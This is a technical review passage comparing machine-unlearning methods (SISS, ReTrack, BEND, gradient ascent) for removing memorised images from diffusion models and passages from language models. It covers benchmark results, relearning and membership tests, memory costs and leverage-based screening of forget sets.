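Stable Diffusion reproduces some of its training images almost exactly when given their captions. Unlearning one of these images is closer to a real copyright or privacy request than unlearning every picture of a ship. Of three recent methods that attempt this, SISS, by Alberti and colleagues, keeps an ascent term, while ReTrack and BEND do not.

SISS is a cheaper way of computing the retain-minus-forget objective. It picks a retained image a_r and a forgotten image a_u, and then makes one noisy image x_t. With probability λ, this is a noisy version of the forgotten image, and otherwise it is a noisy version of the retained one. Both terms of the loss use the same x_t:

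loss = (q_r / m) ‖ε(x_t, t) − e_r‖² − s (q_u / m) ‖ε(x_t, t) − e_u‖²

Here ε is the network's noise prediction, and q_r and q_u are the probability densities of x_t as a noisy version of each image. Their mixture is m = (1 − λ)q_r + λq_u. The targets e_r and e_u are the noise that would have turned each clean image into x_t, and s sets the strength of forgetting. The network runs once per step instead of twice. The weights q_r/m and q_u/m correct for drawing x_t from the mixture, so the expected loss is exactly the retain loss minus s times the forget loss.

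If λ is 0.5, neither weight can exceed 2. When x_t has little noise, it clearly comes from one of the two images, so that image gets a weight near 2 and the other a weight near 0. When x_t is almost pure noise, both weights are near 1. Limiting the weights doesn't limit the squared error, so the objective still has no minimum if s is too large.

*ReTrack* starts from a weakness of ordinary training on the retain set. That training has the right goal, but it almost never visits noisy versions of the forgotten image, so the model's behaviour there hardly changes. ReTrack visits exactly those points. It adds noise to the forgotten image and then trains the network as if the result had come from retained images:

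loss = Σ w_r ‖ε(x_t, t) − (x_t − γ_t a_r)/σ_t‖²

The sum runs over retained images, and the weight w_r is the probability that x_t came from image a_r rather than another retained image. A model trained only on the retain set would ideally predict this weighted average, so the full sum has the same optimum as retraining. In practice, the method sums over only the ten nearest retained images and adds ordinary training on the retain set.

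The paper compared the methods on the MNIST model with added T-shirts, on ten faces from CelebA-HQ at 256 × 256 pixels, and on ten CIFAR-10 images. For MNIST, the table gives the negative log-likelihood of the T-shirts, which should rise if unlearning works. For the other two, it gives SSCD, a copy-detection score that is high when two images resemble each other. To compute this score, the researchers partly covered the forgotten image with noise, had the model restore it, and compared the result with the original.

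| Method | T-shirts: likelihood score | T-shirts: FID | Faces: SSCD | Faces: FID | CIFAR-10: SSCD | CIFAR-10: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.81 | 1.2 | 0.88 | 18.0 | 0.54 | 5.3 |
| Training on retained images only | 1.14 | 2.2 | 0.89 | 22.2 | 0.55 | 8.8 |
| Plain ascent | 14.84 | 276.7 | 0.14 | 424.6 | 0.23 | 81.0 |
| EraseDiff | 8.77 | 6.9 | 0.33 | 113.2 | 0.48 | 29.2 |
| SISS | 4.53 | 3.1 | 0.50 | 22.0 | 0.45 | 9.1 |
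| ReTrack | 8.28 | 2.1 | 0.41 | 21.3 | 0.37 | 8.5 |

Plain ascent ruined all three models within 40 to 60 steps, even on faces and CIFAR-10, where each run had only one image to forget. SISS caused little more damage than ordinary training, so an ascent term need not damage a 256 × 256 model much if a retain term balances it.

*Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* tried to make ascent gentler by raising the loss only at middle levels of noise and only on the coarse parts of the image. On CelebA-HQ this made the restored faces look better, but the FID of newly generated faces was 375, slightly worse than the 360 for ordinary ascent. The same restriction barely changed SISS's FID, which was 23.7 compared with 23.4 without it, and gave better-looking results for the forgotten faces. Choosing where to apply ascent seems to help only when something else keeps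 the model stable.

### How low the scores should go

These benchmarks usually treat a lower SSCD as better, but a model retrained without an image would still restore it fairly well from what it learned from other images. Leghettas and Püschel checked this on CIFAR-10. With the original model, the average SSCD was 0.54 for the ten images to be forgotten and 0.52 for 500 unseen test images. There was almost nothing to remove, and a perfect method would have left the score near 0.52. Training on retained images alone gave 0.55, which looks like a failure in the table but is closer to 0.52 than the scores for SISS or ReTrack.

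The T-shirt results have a similar problem. The retrained model's likelihood score is 6.17. ReTrack went well past that, to 8.28, while SISS stopped short of it in this comparison, at 4.53. (The retrained model's score comes from Alberti and colleagues, whose score for the original model differs slightly from the one in the table, so small gaps mean little.) ReTrack's objective has the same optimum as retraining, but a run of 50 steps may not end near it.

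*Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* gives stronger evidence that SISS overshoots, using a membership test based on the model's prediction error. Before unlearning, the error was 1.3 times as high on held-out images as on training images. After SISS, it was 108 times as high on the forgotten images as on the remaining training images. Limiting the noise levels and frequencies reduced this to about 6 times, which is still far too high. An attacker with access to the errors could easily tell that those images had been deleted.

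### BEND and the 48 memorised images

The standard test on Stable Diffusion uses 48 memorised images. For each one, researchers generate 128 pictures from its caption. Near-copies of the memorised image go into the forget set, and the rest go into the retain set. Both sets therefore contain pictures generated by the model rather than its original training data.

Leghettas and Püschel found that ReTrack's weights, which should spread over several retained images, fell nearly all on the nearest one in this test. This happens because Stable Diffusion represents an image by 16,384 numbers, and with so many numbers even two similar images differ greatly in their distance from a third. The nearest retained image is also often a near-copy of the memorised one. The nearest image's SSCD to the memorised image averaged 0.36, compared with 0.17 for all retained images, and in ten of the 48 cases it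 exceeded 0.5, a level that usually indicates copying.

BEND instead trains the model toward the average of all the retained images for the caption, about 66 of them. An average of many pictures is blurry, and with the usual squared error the model learns to draw blurry pictures. BEND therefore changes the loss. It splits the prediction error into seven bands, from coarse shapes to fine texture, and weights each band separately:

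loss = ½ Σ w_k |error_k|²

where error_k is the part of the error at spatial frequency k. An eighth parameter shifts weight between high and low noise levels. With little weight on the finest bands, a sharp picture with roughly the right composition counts as close to the blurry average.

To find the weights, BEND runs a short unlearning job, generates pictures with the resulting model and scores them for quality, similarity to the memorised image and similarity to the retained pictures. It then adjusts the weights and tries again. The search takes about 35 hours on one graphics card. To avoid tuning on the test images, the researchers searched separately on two halves of the 48 images and used the weights from each half to unlearn the other.

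The table gives the pictures' SSCD similarity to the memorised image and their CLIP-IQA score, an automatic quality rating that ignores the caption. The last column shows how well the pictures match the caption.

| Method | Number of models | SSCD | Quality, memorised captions | Quality, unrelated captions | Match to caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.770 | 0.792 | 0.904 | 0.287 |
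| Training on retained images only | 48 | 0.396 | 0.700 | 0.903 | 0.276 |
| Plain ascent | 48 | 0.015 | 0.319 | 0.837 | 0.129 |
| EraseDiff | 48 | 0.108 | 0.441 | 0.891 | 0.216 |
| SISS | 48 | 0.223 | 0.638 | 0.902 | 0.263 |
| ReTrack, one image per model | 48 | 0.120 | 0.685 | 0.897 | 0.259 |
| ReTrack, all images together | 1 | 0.094 | 0.636 | 0.896 | 0.248 |
| BEND | 1 | 0.084 | 0.811 | 0.922 | 0.246 |

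Plain ascent ruined the pictures for the memorised captions. Their SSCD of 0.015 is well below the 0.1 that unrelated pictures get, which suggests that they no longer looked like ordinary pictures. But quality for unrelated captions fell only from 0.904 to 0.837, a much milder effect than in the VAEs, where forgetting one digit ruined all the digits. One likely reason is that Stable Diffusion's output depends on the caption, so 30 steps of ascent under one caption mostly affect that caption. The evidence is thin, since it covers only twelve unrelated captions and the quality rating doesn't measure whether a picture shows the right thing.

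BEND removed all 48 images from one model in under 50 minutes and kept the original quality rating, though in one of three runs the model still produced a single copy of one image. BEND's advantage over the joint version of ReTrack is in quality, since the difference in SSCD is within the uncertainty. Most of that advantage doesn't require the search. Ignoring the two finest bands and using the same average as the target gave an SSCD of 0.082 and a quality rating of 0.791.

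Despite its high quality rating, BEND produces pictures that match their captions less well than the original model's do. The drop is about as large as joint ReTrack's. BEND's failures are sharp pictures of the wrong thing, while ReTrack's tend to be blurred.

Neither method passed a relearning test. Leghettas and Püschel trained the unlearned models for another 100 steps on only the retained pictures. The average SSCD rose from 0.088 to 0.166 for BEND and from 0.093 to 0.159 for ReTrack. In some runs, the models again produced copies of as many as eight of the 48 memorised images.

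This suggests that both methods had suppressed the images, but the test did not include a retrained model for comparison. Some of the retained pictures closely resemble the memorised ones, so a retrained Stable Diffusion might also move toward the memorised ones. The researchers note that a model retrained on near-duplicates of a deleted image might still produce similar content, which BEND suppresses.

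### Raising the loss on text

A language model reads a passage as a sequence of tokens and predicts each one from those before it. Its loss on a passage is

loss(x) = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

often divided by the number of tokens. Gradient ascent raises this sum, so it makes every token in the passage less likely.

A language model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, ascent pushes its score down with a strength of 1 − p. The push is only 0.01 for a memorised token with p = 0.99, but it grows to 0.5 at p = 0.5 and is close to 1 once the token is nearly impossible. A well-memorised passage may therefore seem unaffected by ascent for a while and then disappear quickly. The push on a score levels off, whereas the slope of a diffusion model's squared error keeps growing. But the push never stops, so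 the loss has no upper limit.

Random guessing again gives a rough reference point. Llama-2 chooses among 32,000 tokens, so a model that guessed at random would have a loss of log 32,000, or about 10.4 per token. If ascent raises the loss on a passage above that, the model predicts the passage worse than random guessing would.

Ascent also acts on tokens that the model should not forget. Suppose the forget set contains the answer "She was born in Lisbon". Only "Lisbon" is specific to the person, but ascent also lowers the probability of "was born in", which the model uses in thousands of other answers. A retain term can restore that probability because those words are common in the retained data.

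### What language-model tests add

Most of the evidence comes from TOFU, the benchmark with invented authors. Zhang and colleagues saw a model with 7 billion parameters collapse there under plain ascent, so size alone does not make the method safe. Fan and colleagues' results showed that adding a retain term is better at protecting general ability than at achieving removal.

TOFU has an advantage over the tests on large image models because its model learns about the authors in a short final round of extra training. Retraining therefore means repeating only that round, without the authors to be forgotten. The benchmark includes a model retrained this way, which makes it possible to test removal at 7 billion parameters. However, facts learned in a brief final round may be easier to remove than facts that appeared many times in the original training data.

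Gradient ascent on a large language model needs a lot of memory, even though the ascent step itself takes little compute. Updating all 7 billion parameters with Adam means storing the parameters, their gradients and two running averages, which takes about 112 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Keeping a separate retain gradient for a projection adds another 28 gigabytes. A company can manage this but most academic groups can't, which is one reason to update only a small set of added parameters.

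### Screening a forget set in advance

The two measures of Zhao and colleagues, self-leverage (K_ff) and cross-leverage (K_rf), are meant to help a developer judge whether a forget set is risky before unlearning starts.

For linear regression, the developer can calculate both without retraining, and can even predict the retrained model's error. If e⁺ is the current model's error on the forget set and e⁻ is the retrained model's, then

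e⁻ = (I + K_ff/n) e⁺

where n is the number of training examples. In the ten-number example, the current model outputs 1 for the forgotten 10, so e⁺ is −9. K_ff/n is 1/9, which gives e⁻ = −10. This is correct, since the retrained model outputs 0.

A slightly larger example shows why the two measures should be read together. Suppose we have ten training examples, one of which is to be forgotten, and a penalty strength of 0.1. If the example to forget has the same input as the other nine, its self-leverage and cross-leverage are both 1. The retain-minus-forget objective then has a minimum for any weight up to 10, but any error the forget term adds also appears in full on the retained examples. If the example instead depends on a feature that no other example has, its cross-leverage is 0, so forgetting it doesn't change the retained outputs. But its self-leverage is 10, so the objective has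 no minimum once the weight reaches 1.

In a language model, a phrase like "was born in" would be more like the shared input, and an author's unusual name more like the separate feature. A developer could give a small weight to forget sets with high self-leverage, and could expect damage to retained answers when cross-leverage is high.

The full matrix of second derivatives for a model with 7 billion parameters would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so Zhao and colleagues use approximations in their tests on TOFU. Such approximations failed on a realistic MNIST run, so a low leverage score doesn't guarantee that ascent will work, though a high one is still a reason to be careful with a forget set.
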